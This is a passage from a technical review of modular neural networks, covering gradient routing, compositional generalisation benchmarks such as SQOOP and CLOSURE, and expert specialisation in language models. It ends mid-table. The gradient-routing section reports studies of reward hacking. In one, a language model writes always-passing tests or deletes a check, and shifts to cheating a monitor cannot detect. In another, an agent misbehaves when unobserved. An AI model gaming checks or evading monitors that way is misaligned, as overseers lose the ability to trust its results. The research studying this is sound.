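The method doesn't need the answer to the second question in a pair, so Gupta and colleagues could generate that question from templates, such as "What were the field goals?" Each source of pairs improved the question-answering score, and combining them all worked best. The modules' outputs also became more accurate, although the pairs didn't specify what those outputs should be.

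### Do faithful modules generalise better?

Subramanian and colleagues tested the common assumption that a network handles new questions better when its modules perform their intended sub-tasks, and got opposite results on their two datasets.

The NLVR2 tests used three kinds of held-out plan: plans with more than seven modules, plans with at least two filters, and plans that combine filter with with-relation. The more faithful networks did not consistently do better on these plans, and the Layer-count network, which was the least faithful, tended to do best.

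On DROP, the network was trained on questions that ask for a maximum or use "greater than" and tested on questions that ask for a minimum or use "less than". With correct plans provided throughout, it scored 32.3 without module targets and 78.3 with them.

The design of the text modules helps explain the second result. Find-min-num has no trainable weights of its own. It calls find-num, which gives a probability to each number in the paragraph, and then calculates how likely each number is to be the smallest of three drawn from that distribution. Find-max-num does the same for the largest.

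Suppose a paragraph reports field goals of 20, 35 and 50 yards (the probabilities are made up):

| Output of find-num for 20, 35 and 50 yards | Probability that the longest is 50 | Probability that the shortest is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (faithful) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 (shortcut) | nearly 1 | 0.06 |

On questions about the longest field goal, the shortcut gives the right answer a higher probability than the faithful output does, so training on final answers reinforces it. The shortcut fails on questions about the shortest field goal because find-num has already discarded the number that find-min-num needs. Module targets keep find-num from discarding that number, so the untrained find-min-num works the first time the network uses it.

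Nothing comparable happened in the NLVR2 tests. The held-out plans used familiar modules in longer or different arrangements, and every plan still ended in a count. Layer-count receives the visual features and LXMERT receives the whole sentence, so the network could probably answer new sentences the same way as the old ones, without relying on find. The most faithful network in these tests also had an F1 of only 0.47, which may be too low for any benefit to appear.

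Faithfulness therefore seems to matter for generalisation when a new plan needs an intermediate result that a shortcut would have discarded. The DROP experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the module targets also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates. But the 46-point increase is hard to attribute to that information alone, since similar targets added about one point on ordinary test questions.

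### Letting the data decide which weights learn

Another way to keep a module to its role is to control which examples can change its weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use the whole network to compute the output but block some of the gradients during backpropagation. For example, text about viruses might update only a chosen block of neurons.

If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask chosen for the current example, the method replaces a with

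m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms add up to a, so the layer's output doesn't change. The gradient passing back through it is multiplied by m. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 prevents the example from updating anything through that route.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for the other digits it produced almost the same blur every time.

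They also trained a small agent to walk to one of two kinds of square in a grid, diamonds (wanted) and ghosts (unwanted). The agent had a module for each kind and a gate that mixed the modules' outputs. When the trainers could see which square the agent had reached, only the module for that kind learned from the run. When they couldn't, both modules learned from it. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares visible to the trainers, it performed about as well as ordinary methods did with six times as many visible squares. An agent trained with rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see them and to walk to nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

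### Absorption

The diamond module had to learn from many unlabelled runs. Cloud and colleagues attribute its success to what they call *absorption*. Once labelled examples have taught one part of a network a skill, that part also helps with similar unlabelled examples. The error on those examples is then small, so training does little to teach the other parts the skill. The same process lets the find module take over the filter module's work in a module network. In gradient routing, the designer chooses which part learns the skill first.

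When only the word "California" was routed to one of the numbers passed between a language model's layers, that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

Their test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, is less clear than it first appears. They routed 20 words related to virology to a block of neurons and then deleted the block. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion initially harmed general ability at least as much. After a little retraining on general text and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. Performance on virology was harder to recover, but the block had clearly helped the model predict general text too.

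In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter. They calculated all the gradients normally, but for labelled examples of the unwanted subject they updated only the chosen block. On some of the other text, they switched the block off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

They tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one version, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had no label. After deletion, the model still knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

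Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by turning off the masks in a trained model and measuring the gradients. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the Spanish block than English text did, which fits the explanation. In a separate test on Wikipedia, removing biology this way required about 5% extra computation. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

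### Larger models and agents

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models with a shared core and a small added module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but updated the core only some of the time. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model that had never trained on its subject.

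Roland and colleagues express performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When half the training data had no labels, the models scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules were off. Filtering out the labelled text instead gave 0.85, so much more of the unwanted knowledge remained. The modules also worked together, as virology performance stayed the same when all four were on, even though training on labelled text had never used that combination. The researchers call the work preliminary and don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would make the modules less separate.

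*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that, in a mixture of experts, hazardous knowledge stayed in its designated experts during later training because the router kept sending the relevant text to those experts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides knowledge more finely, giving each source of training text its own combination of removable neurons.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote solutions to arithmetic puzzles along with a test for each, and got the full reward if the solution passed the test. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes or by deleting the check that it had used each number only once. An automatic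 monitor detected the first kind of cheating but missed the second.

Penalising the detected cheating stopped it, but the model then cheated by the undetected method in about 26% of its attempts. Ward and colleagues instead rewarded the detected cheating but confined the resulting updates to a removable block. After they deleted the block, the model hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they used the same blocks without routing those updates to the removable one, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts.

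Absorption probably doesn't explain this result. The model had found an easy way to cheat and never explored the undetected ways, so there was little for the block to absorb. In smaller environments, Ward and colleagues didn't find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They add that the method can fail if the model only cheats, because it then has no honest attempts to learn from, or if some of the useful skill ends up in the block that gets deleted.

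All these methods need a person or program to label part of the data. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried replacing the labels with directions in the model's internal activity and found that this worked, but not in realistic settings.

### Routing gradients in a module network

Gradient routing controls where a network learns something (functional specialisation), but not the form of a module's output. Deleting the virology module shows that it held virology knowledge, but nobody can interpret the numbers that the module adds to the core's. An attend[truck] module trained this way could still pass on the truck's colour in a private code.

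Blocking gradients might still help keep find and filter from merging. Training on "there are two black dogs" can push find[dogs] to mark only the black dogs, while training on "there are two dogs" doesn't. A builder could use both sentences to train filter and count, but block the gradient to find whenever a filter follows it. Find would then learn only from plans that need all the dogs, and filter would have to learn to remove the ones that aren't black. The plan already shows which sentences contain a filter, so this would require no new labels, but it would require enough sentences without a filter. None of these experiments tried this on a network with plans. Such a test should also use a count module with no access to the image, because otherwise count could still learn to find the objects itself.

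## Testing modules in new combinations

A builder can also test modules without labelling their outputs, by running them in a plan that did not appear in training. Suppose the training questions ask for the colour of trucks and cats, but for the location of cats only. If attend[truck] marks trucks, the new plan classify[where](attend[truck]) should work the first time, because classify[where] already learned to use that kind of map when it was trained with attend[cat]. If attend[truck] instead learned to produce an output that only classify[color] can use, because it was never trained with any other module, the new plan should fail.

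*Systematic generalisation* means handling new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. Two earlier experiments give little evidence about this ability. The SHAPES run with held-out six-module questions tested generalisation to longer questions more than to new combinations, and the crafting agent had only two held-out sketches.

Passing such a test shows that the modules work together in a common format, but not that each one performs the sub-task it is named for. If every attend module output a mirror image of the correct map, and every later module interpreted its input as mirrored, all the new plans would work even though every map was wrong. A failed test doesn't show which module is at fault.

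### Building a test from pairs of objects

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), a test that controls exactly which combinations a system is trained on. Each picture is 64 pixels square and contains five letters or digits in random places. Each question asks whether one object is in a certain spatial relation to another, such as "is there an A left of a B?"

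The construction is easy to copy:

1. List the elements. SQOOP has 36 objects (26 letters and 10 digits) and four relations (left of, right of, above and below), which give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.
2. For each left-hand object, choose k right-hand objects at random. Train on those pairs only, with all four relations, which makes 144k questions.
3. Test on the remaining 144(35 − k) questions.
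4. Use the same number of training examples for every k, so that only their variety changes. SQOOP always has about a million.
5. Add a control with k = 35, where training includes every question and only the test pictures are new. A system that fails the control can't do the task at all, so its failures at lower k reveal nothing about recombination.

The pictures also have to rule out easy guesses. When the answer to "is there an A left of a B?" is no, the picture still contains an A and a B. It also has an A to the left of something else, and something else to the left of a B. A system therefore has to find both objects and compare their positions.

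The hardest version is k = 1, where each object on the left has only one partner on the right in training. Training then has 144 questions with nearly 7,000 pictures each, and the test has 4,896 questions. If A's only partner is B, the word "B" adds no information to a question that starts with "A", and a system can learn to look for B whenever it reads "A". Choosing partners at random makes the test harder still, because on average about 13 of the 36 objects never appear on the right in training. A system then has to handle those objects in a part of the question where it has never seen them.

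### The same modules in a tree and in a chain

Bahdanau and colleagues kept their module network as simple as possible. Every question uses three modules of the same design, one for each object word and one for the relation. They connected them in two ways:

```
tree:   left_of( A(image), B(image) )
chain:  left_of( B( A(image) ) )
```

They compared these networks with MAC and with FiLM, a single network in which the question rescales and shifts the image features at several layers. MAC and FiLM both have error rates below 1% on the control, so they can do the task.

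At k = 1, the tree answered nearly every new question correctly, while MAC got 13.7% wrong and FiLM 34.7%. The chain did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, although it had the same kind of modules as the tree and also received the correct words. It still did badly at k = 18, when training covers about half of all pairs, but had little difficulty with the control. Five chains trained from different starting weights hardly agreed on the new questions, which suggests that their answers to them were close to random.

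The way the modules are connected explains much of this. In the tree, the module for A receives only the image, so its output can't depend on the other object in the question. The relation module receives the outputs of the two object modules but not the objects' names. Finding each object and comparing their positions is a simple way to answer the training questions, and it works for any pair.

In the chain, B's module has to find B in the output of A's module. When B is A's only partner in training, training doesn't reward A's module for preserving information about C, D or any other object. On a test question about A and C, the input to C's module may therefore no longer contain the information needed to find C. The chain improved to roughly the level of MAC and FiLM when Bahdanau and colleagues gave the image to all three of its modules, which supports this explanation. It still fell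 well short of the tree, perhaps because each later module could still rely on the identity of the object before it.

MAC's average combines runs with very different results. At k = 1, its error rate was only about 0.5% in 3 of 15 runs. A general network can therefore learn a solution that works on new combinations, but training on these questions doesn't reliably produce one.

### Learning the plan

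The tree relied on human knowledge of how to connect the modules and which word to give each one. Bahdanau and colleagues tried having the network learn each of these in turn.

To learn the connections, the network ran both the tree and the chain and mixed their answers. If p is the weight on the tree, a is the probability that the tree gives to the right answer and b is the chain's, the loss for one question is

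L = −log(pa + (1 − p)b)

and its derivative with respect to p is

dL/dp = −(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Training therefore raises p only while the tree does better than the chain *on the training questions*. Once both answer those correctly, a and b are nearly equal and p stops changing, even if the chain would fail on every new pair. A low starting value of p makes this worse. At p = 0.1, the chain's gradient has nine times the weight of the tree's, other things being equal, so the modules first learn to work in a chain.

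The results depended heavily on the starting value. The two module types were Residual, which has separate weights for each word, and Find, which shares weights across words and uses the word only to rescale features.

| Module | Starting p | Final p, k = 1 | Errors, k = 1 (%) | Final p, k = 18 | Errors, k = 18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.59 | 4.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
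| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5 | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

Bahdanau and colleagues point out that a starting value as high as 0.1 would be very lucky in a realistic task, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

In the second row, the network made few errors even though it never settled on the tree. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two plans separately, the same modules were right about 99% of the time as a tree and 60% as a chain. In the mixture, the tree's confident answers usually outweighed the chain's. If the tree gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 and the chain gives it 0.30 (made-up numbers), a mixture with p = 0.56 gives it 0.68, which is correct but unsure. This uncertainty showed up in the loss on test questions, which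 was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the network that started at p = 0.9. When a network can mix plans, it is therefore worth checking the loss as well as the accuracy, and running each plan alone.

### Learning which word goes to which module

In the other experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree but let each module learn how much weight to give each of the three words, as in Hu and colleagues' end-to-end network. The errors on new pairs, with MAC for comparison, were:

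| System | k = 1 (%) | k = 2 (%) | k = 18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with learned word weights | 27.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| MAC | 13.7 | 9.2 | 0.5 |

At k = 2, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth got 26% wrong. Most of the improvement came from giving each object one extra partner, though the number of training examples stayed the same. This is probably because a module can find B from the word "A" when B is A's only partner. When A has two partners, "A" no longer determines the other object, so some module has to use the second word.

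To check whether the modules had divided the words between them, Bahdanau and colleagues defined an attention-quality measure, κ. Write α(m, w) for the weight that module m gives to word w, X and Y for the two object words and R for the relation word. Then

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of [ max over m in {1, 2} of α(m, w) / (1 − α(m, R)) ]

Dividing by 1 − α(m, R) removes the effect of any weight on the relation word. The formula then takes the best module for each object word and keeps the lower of the two results. Here is a made-up example:

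| | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Weight on R | X's share without R | Y's share without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Module 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The best share for X is 0.80 and the best for Y is 0.60, so κ is 0.60, the smaller of the two. κ is 1 when each module uses a different object word and 0 when both use only X.

At k = 1, runs with a high κ generalised, while most runs with a low κ didn't. At k = 2, many runs did well with a κ of only about 0.6. When κ was computed for MAC's twelve steps, it was close to 1 in every run that generalised perfectly. But a high κ may not be enough, because MAC did worse than in its own successful runs when Bahdanau and colleagues forced half of its steps to use X and the other half to use Y.

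κ is therefore a warning sign that is easy to compute, since it needs no labelled pictures. A low value shows that two modules are each doing part of a sub-task that the plan assigns to one of them, but it doesn't show what either module does with its word.

### How finely to divide the network

Even when the plan is correct, a builder has to decide how many sub-tasks should share a module. One module could look for every colour, with the colour as an input, or each colour could have its own module. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) compared using one module for all sub-tasks, one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all the colours), and one for each sub-task. They varied this separately for the image encoder (which computes the features), the modules that follow the plan, and the final classifier.

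Their main test used the ten handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three lighting conditions. Training contained only some of the 450 possible combinations. All the networks had the correct plans and scored close to 100% on combinations they had seen in training.

Networks with a separate image encoder for each group of sub-tasks did best on new combinations in all four tasks, in some cases by about 15 points. Dividing only the later stages into groups helped less, and sharing everything was worst. Giving every sub-task its own module throughout fell between the best and worst. Training on ten times as many examples didn't change the results, so a lack of data doesn't explain them.

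This finding matters in practice because most module networks share one image encoder. A plausible explanation is that a shared encoder can learn "red seven" as a single feature if sevens are usually red in training, while an encoder that serves only colour questions gains less from recognising sevens. This resembles Jarvis and colleagues' result that modules have to divide their inputs as well as their outputs.

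The benefit was smaller on more complex scenes. In CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, cubes and cylinders have different sets of colours in training and swap them at test time. Group encoders raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2% to 77.3% but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions asking for a shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two shapes match.

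D'Amario and colleagues also tested a harder version of SQOOP, in which each picture contains only the two objects named in the question. The tree's score fell from 99.8% to 84% with shared weights, and from 99.96% to 88.5% with separate weights for each word. If object A appears only with object B in training, a module can succeed by marking whatever isn't B. The near-perfect results on the original SQOOP therefore depended on the three extra objects in each picture as well as on the tree. Including plenty of other objects should help modules learn to find the named ones.

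### Familiar phrases in unfamiliar questions

SQOOP has only one kind of question. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested systems that had already learned CLEVR's long and varied questions. The best systems scored 97 to 99% on CLEVR.

CLEVR questions often identify an object by a property it shares with another, as in "the cube that is the same size as the brown ball". But these matching phrases appear only in certain kinds of question. For example, they never appear in questions that compare two objects, or after the word "or". CLOSURE puts them in new positions like these in seven sets of 3,600 test questions, using CLEVR pictures and only phrases that already appear in CLEVR.

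These are the accuracies on four of the sets, in per cent. The array modules, from Johnson and colleagues, pass large arrays of numbers to one another.

| Where the matching phrase appears | FiLM | MAC | Array modules, correct plans | Vector modules, correct plans | Vector modules, predicted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a comparison of two objects | 66.2 | 65.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| Inside a phrase about position | 62.0 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
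| After "or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 |
| Joined to a position by "and" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 |

Even with the correct plan for every question here, the array modules got more than half of the "or" questions wrong. Their designers meant them to be reusable in any plan, but the modules had evidently adapted to the plans they were trained in.

Bahdanau and colleagues used the vector modules as a remedy. Each one takes the maximum of every feature over all locations and passes on a vector of these maximums instead of a whole array. Each also receives the image directly, while with array modules only the first step of a plan does. Further experiments suggested that taking the maximum was the important change, which fits the earlier evidence that narrow channels make modules more likely to specialise.

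This improvement doesn't make the modules easier to check. A person can't read the vector as a map, and a module that receives the image can repeat an earlier module's work, as Subramanian and colleagues' count module probably did. A network can therefore pass a recombination test while its modules share work in ways the plan doesn't show.

It is also unclear why array modules fail here when very similar ones solved SQOOP in a tree, a question Bahdanau and colleagues left open. The cause may be the long chains in CLEVR's plans, where each array module works only on the previous one's output, whereas both object modules in SQOOP's tree received the image.

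### Plans for new questions

The last two columns of the CLOSURE table show how much accuracy the vector modules lose when a trained generator predicts the plans. The loss is largest on the "or" and "and" questions.

Another system's results confirm that the plans were at fault. NS-VQA converts the picture into a list of objects and runs the plan on it with ordinary code, so it has no modules that could adapt to their neighbours. It scores 99.8% on CLEVR but only 69.5% on the "or" questions and 33.3% on the "and" questions. The generator was trained on 700,000 correct plans and still couldn't put familiar steps together in an unfamiliar order.

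Bahdanau and colleagues fixed most of this by retraining the systems with 36 questions from each of the seven sets. When the questions came with correct plans, the vector modules scored 92.3% on the "or" questions and 87.8% on the "and" questions. With answers only, the "or" score was just as good, but the "and" score was 40.8%, because the generator gave the right plans so little probability that the search never tried one. MAC, which needs no plans, reached 93.0% on the "and" questions with the same examples. It improved less on comparisons, reaching 80.7%.

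Someone testing modules should therefore supply correct plans, as Subramanian and colleagues did. A test of the whole system should use the plans it will have in practice, and the report should give the scores with both kinds of plan.

### Transformers with assigned modules

The networks in these tests are small by current standards, and most date from before Transformers became the usual design. A Transformer is a stack of layers in which every part of the input can draw information from every other part. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) asked whether dividing a Transformer into modules would still help.

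A standard Transformer in their experiments has 12 layers and runs all of them for every question. In their module network, each sub-task has its own layer, and the plan determines which layers run. They trained all the models on CLEVR and gave the modular ones correct plans. One standard Transformer also received the correct plan, as a sequence of words in place of the question.

| System | CLEVR (%) | CLOSURE (%) |
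|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with the question | 97.4 | 57.4 |
| Transformer, with the plan as words | 97.1 | 64.5 |
| 26 modules, one for each sub-task | 98.0 | 90.9 |
| 12 modules, each for a group of similar sub-tasks | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| 12 modules, each for a random group of sub-tasks | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| 12 modules, assigned by position in the plan | 92.2 | 68.4 |

The Transformer that received the plan as words gained only seven points, so providing the plan isn't enough. Size doesn't explain the difference either, because 12 one-layer modules have as many weights as the 12-layer Transformer. Connecting the modules in a tree instead of a single sequence raised the 26-module network's score to 95.4%.

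In the last row, the modules always run in the same order, whatever the sub-task. They did little better than the Transformer with the plan, so the benefit came from always using the same weights for the same sub-task.

Modules that handled random groups of sub-tasks worked in new combinations about as well as modules with one coherent job. The plan tells a module which sub-task to perform each time, so the module only has to perform that sub-task correctly and doesn't need a single role that a person could name. A good score on new combinations therefore doesn't show that a module has such a role.

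Modules didn't help with every kind of new combination. On CLEVR-CoGenT's swapped colours, the modular versions scored about 80%, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary Transformer and 81.7% for the Transformer given the plan. All of them used the same image features, and recombining sub-tasks can't separate colour from shape if the features have already merged them. Better pretrained features raised every score by six to nine points.

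The advantage also shrank on photographs. On new combinations of phrases from GQA, the tree of modules scored 53.7%, the Transformer 47.7% and the Transformer with the plan 52.2%. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference between the two systems that had the plan is three questions.

### General models without assigned modules

Whether a general network needs assigned modules seems to depend largely on how varied its training data is. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, reran SQOOP with newer designs, including a small Transformer. Every system was nearly perfect on familiar pairs. On new pairs at k = 1, the best scored 72.9% and the next best 67.8%. From k = 8 upwards, the Transformer and three other systems did about equally well.

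The best system was Willems and colleagues' own SyncNet, whose unnamed modules receive different regions of the picture. Swapping the regions between the trained modules reduced accuracy to chance, so the modules weren't interchangeable. Willems and colleagues note that this doesn't show what any module computes. They didn't test MAC, which averaged 86.3% in the original SQOOP experiments, or a module network with a supplied tree, so their results show only that SyncNet beat the other systems they chose to test.

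Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of variety and quantity of training data separately. They trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as colour and shape, and controlled how many combinations each value appeared in. With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, the classifiers were still much less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones. Training on more combinations narrowed this gap, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) likewise reports that more data of the same kind slightly lowered accuracy on new pairings of shape and colour.

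Uselis and colleagues also describe what a network has to learn to manage without modules. Suppose its internal vector for a red square is simply a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Then

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square

and the network can handle a blue square after seeing only the other three. They proved that with such vectors, provided the individual properties are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to classify all the rest. Networks trained from scratch came close to this structure only after seeing more than about three quarters of the combinations. The pretrained image models CLIP and DINO had it in part. They did better on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, but no model was perfect.

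The evidence from language is similar. In COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training sentences but as subjects in the test sentences. Small Transformers do badly on these test sentences. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found that ordinary Transformers generalised better when the training sentences were more varied in structure.

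Moisio and colleagues also discuss whether such tests are fair. On one view, a test is fair only if each operation was trained on every form of input it will receive in the test. CLOSURE might fail that standard, because CLEVR never puts a matching phrase in a comparison. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict. The vector modules' results support their view to some extent, since the modules correctly answered 98.5% of the comparisons with matching phrases. However, the modules were given the plans, so they didn't have to solve the grammatical part of the problem.

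Other tests suggest that variety alone isn't enough. For *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained Transformers on 30 million puzzles in which a sequence of moves has to turn one grid of digits into another. The largest model, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of new puzzles made the same way as the training puzzles. It solved 55.3% of a set in which the moves interact more, often cancelling one another's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third. Length explained part of the difficulty in that third, but the gap between the two sets remained at lengths covered in training. When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions or gave the model all but the last move, it did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles. SQOOP and CLOSURE lack both difficulties, because their objects don't change one another and the question largely determines the steps.

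None of these experiments tested a leading general model, and most of the networks were tiny in comparison. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) did use pretrained vision-language models, including CLIP and ViLT, and found that even after further training they didn't represent spatial relations separately from the objects involved. But those models are several generations old.

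Current models are hard to test properly because their training data probably includes most combinations a tester would think of. Moisio and colleagues mention earlier work in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the COGS test sentences. The pretraining data already contained those sentence structures, so the result shows that a model with broad enough training may not need to recombine what it has learned, but it doesn't show that the model can. For a fair comparison with a module network, a tester could invent new symbols and relations, train both systems on a few of the pairs, and test them on the rest.

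## Finding specialised parts when no roles were assigned

Most neural networks in use have no plans or named modules, so anyone studying how they divide a task has to find both the parts and what each one does. One way is to train the network so that parts form, then examine what each part does. Another is to pick a sub-task and search a trained network for the part that does it.

### Making groups of neurons compete for images

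Rossigneux and Haroun took the first approach with a method called Sparse Competitive Modules. They took a small image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each and divided one layer into four modules. In the simplest version, each module is a block of 128 neighbouring neurons. Training determines which examples train which module, whereas in gradient routing a person decides this.

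For each image:

1. The network computes the outputs of all the neurons in the layer.
2. The method calculates each module's *energy* Eₖ, the square root of the sum of its squared outputs.
3. It keeps the outputs of the module with the highest energy and sets all the others to zero.
4. The next layer works with what remains.

This needs no separate router, because a module wins an image simply by responding to it strongly. The classification loss then updates only the winning module in that layer. To prevent module collapse, Rossigneux and Haroun turned the energies into probabilities q with a softmax and added a routing term to the loss:

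loss = classification loss + 0.1 × [average of H(q) − H(average of q)]

Here H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ is the entropy, and both averages run over a batch of images. These are the two entropies that Kirsch and colleagues tracked to detect collapse, but here training optimises them directly. Three extreme cases show the effect with four modules:

| How the images use the modules | Average entropy per image | Entropy of average use | Routing term |
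|---|---|---|---|
| All images choose the same module | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image spreads evenly over all four | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Each image chooses one, and all four are equally popular | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the third case. The routing term doesn't use the class labels and doesn't depend on which images are grouped together, so any grouping by subject has to come from the classification loss.

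In most of the experiments, the modules also competed for neurons. Rossigneux and Haroun arranged the neurons in a circle, let each neuron belong partly to several nearby modules, and let training widen one module by narrowing the others. The competition barely affected accuracy but made the modules more specialised.

### How specialised the competing modules became

On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the network with four modules in its second hidden layer scored 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and the module chosen for it, which was 0.65 out of a maximum of 1.39. For the ordinary network, it was 0.04 when they treated the block with the highest energy as the chosen module. Classes from the same broad group went to the same module about three times as often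 as expected by chance.

Networks with more modules tended to subdivide these groups. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a four-module network, 28% still shared one in a separately trained eight-module network, compared with 14% for random assignments. If every module had split into two equal halves, slightly under half of the pairs would have stayed together. Accuracy was 56.8% with 16 modules, compared with 51.0% for a network with a trained router. The method also worked on two larger standard designs, ResNet-18 and a small vision Transformer, with accuracy within a percentage point of the originals.

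The ablation results are less impressive. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that its images chose most often. They then removed one module at a time and compared the damage to its own classes with the damage to all the others:

| Network and layer | Loss of accuracy on own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
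| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network had almost the same gap as modules that had competed throughout training. The competing modules had a higher ratio, though. Removing one hurt its own classes twice as much as the others, compared with one and a half times as much in the ordinary network. Only the third layer showed a clear difference, and the figures come from a single training run. Mutual information rose about eighteenfold in the second layer, so a builder who looked only at that number would greatly overestimate how much each class depends on its module.

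Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the routing term but with all the modules active. Its modules became associated with particular classes too, but they worked poorly when the network used only one at a time. A module can therefore respond mainly to dogs but still recognise them poorly without the other modules.

They describe the experiments as a controlled setting and name larger networks, including language models, as the next step. They divided at most three layers, which isn't enough to show that a whole network computes in modules or to recover a complete *circuit*, a chain of parts that carries out one computation across layers.

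### What experts in language models specialise in

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, so they contain unnamed modules. For each token, the router in a layer selects 4 of 32 experts in gpt-oss-20b and 8 of 64 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Researchers disagree about whether these experts have roles that a person could name.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts in mixture-of-experts models do specialise, and that they specialise in narrow tasks rather than subjects such as biology. To label an expert, they first found the 20 passages where it had its strongest effect, measured by the length of its output vector times the weight from the router. They gave a language model these passages and the words that the expert made more likely, and it wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model then used the description to tell 10 passages where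 the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. Most labels got an F1 above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the endings of chemical names. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues also used the labels to write new test sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the labelled expert made the largest contribution to the target word or was among the top eight in its layer. In 80% of cases, it didn't run at all on sentences written for other experts. The label therefore predicts when the expert runs. Ranking in the top eight shows little more than that, because only eight experts in a layer run on each token, and any of them that raises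 the target word's score at all will rank that high. They present the test as causal, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing any experts.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde gave labels made by the same method a harder test, with 15 passages where the expert ran and 85 where it didn't. The label also had to match a highlighted word in its context. These are the F1 scores:

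| Basis for predicting when an expert runs | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
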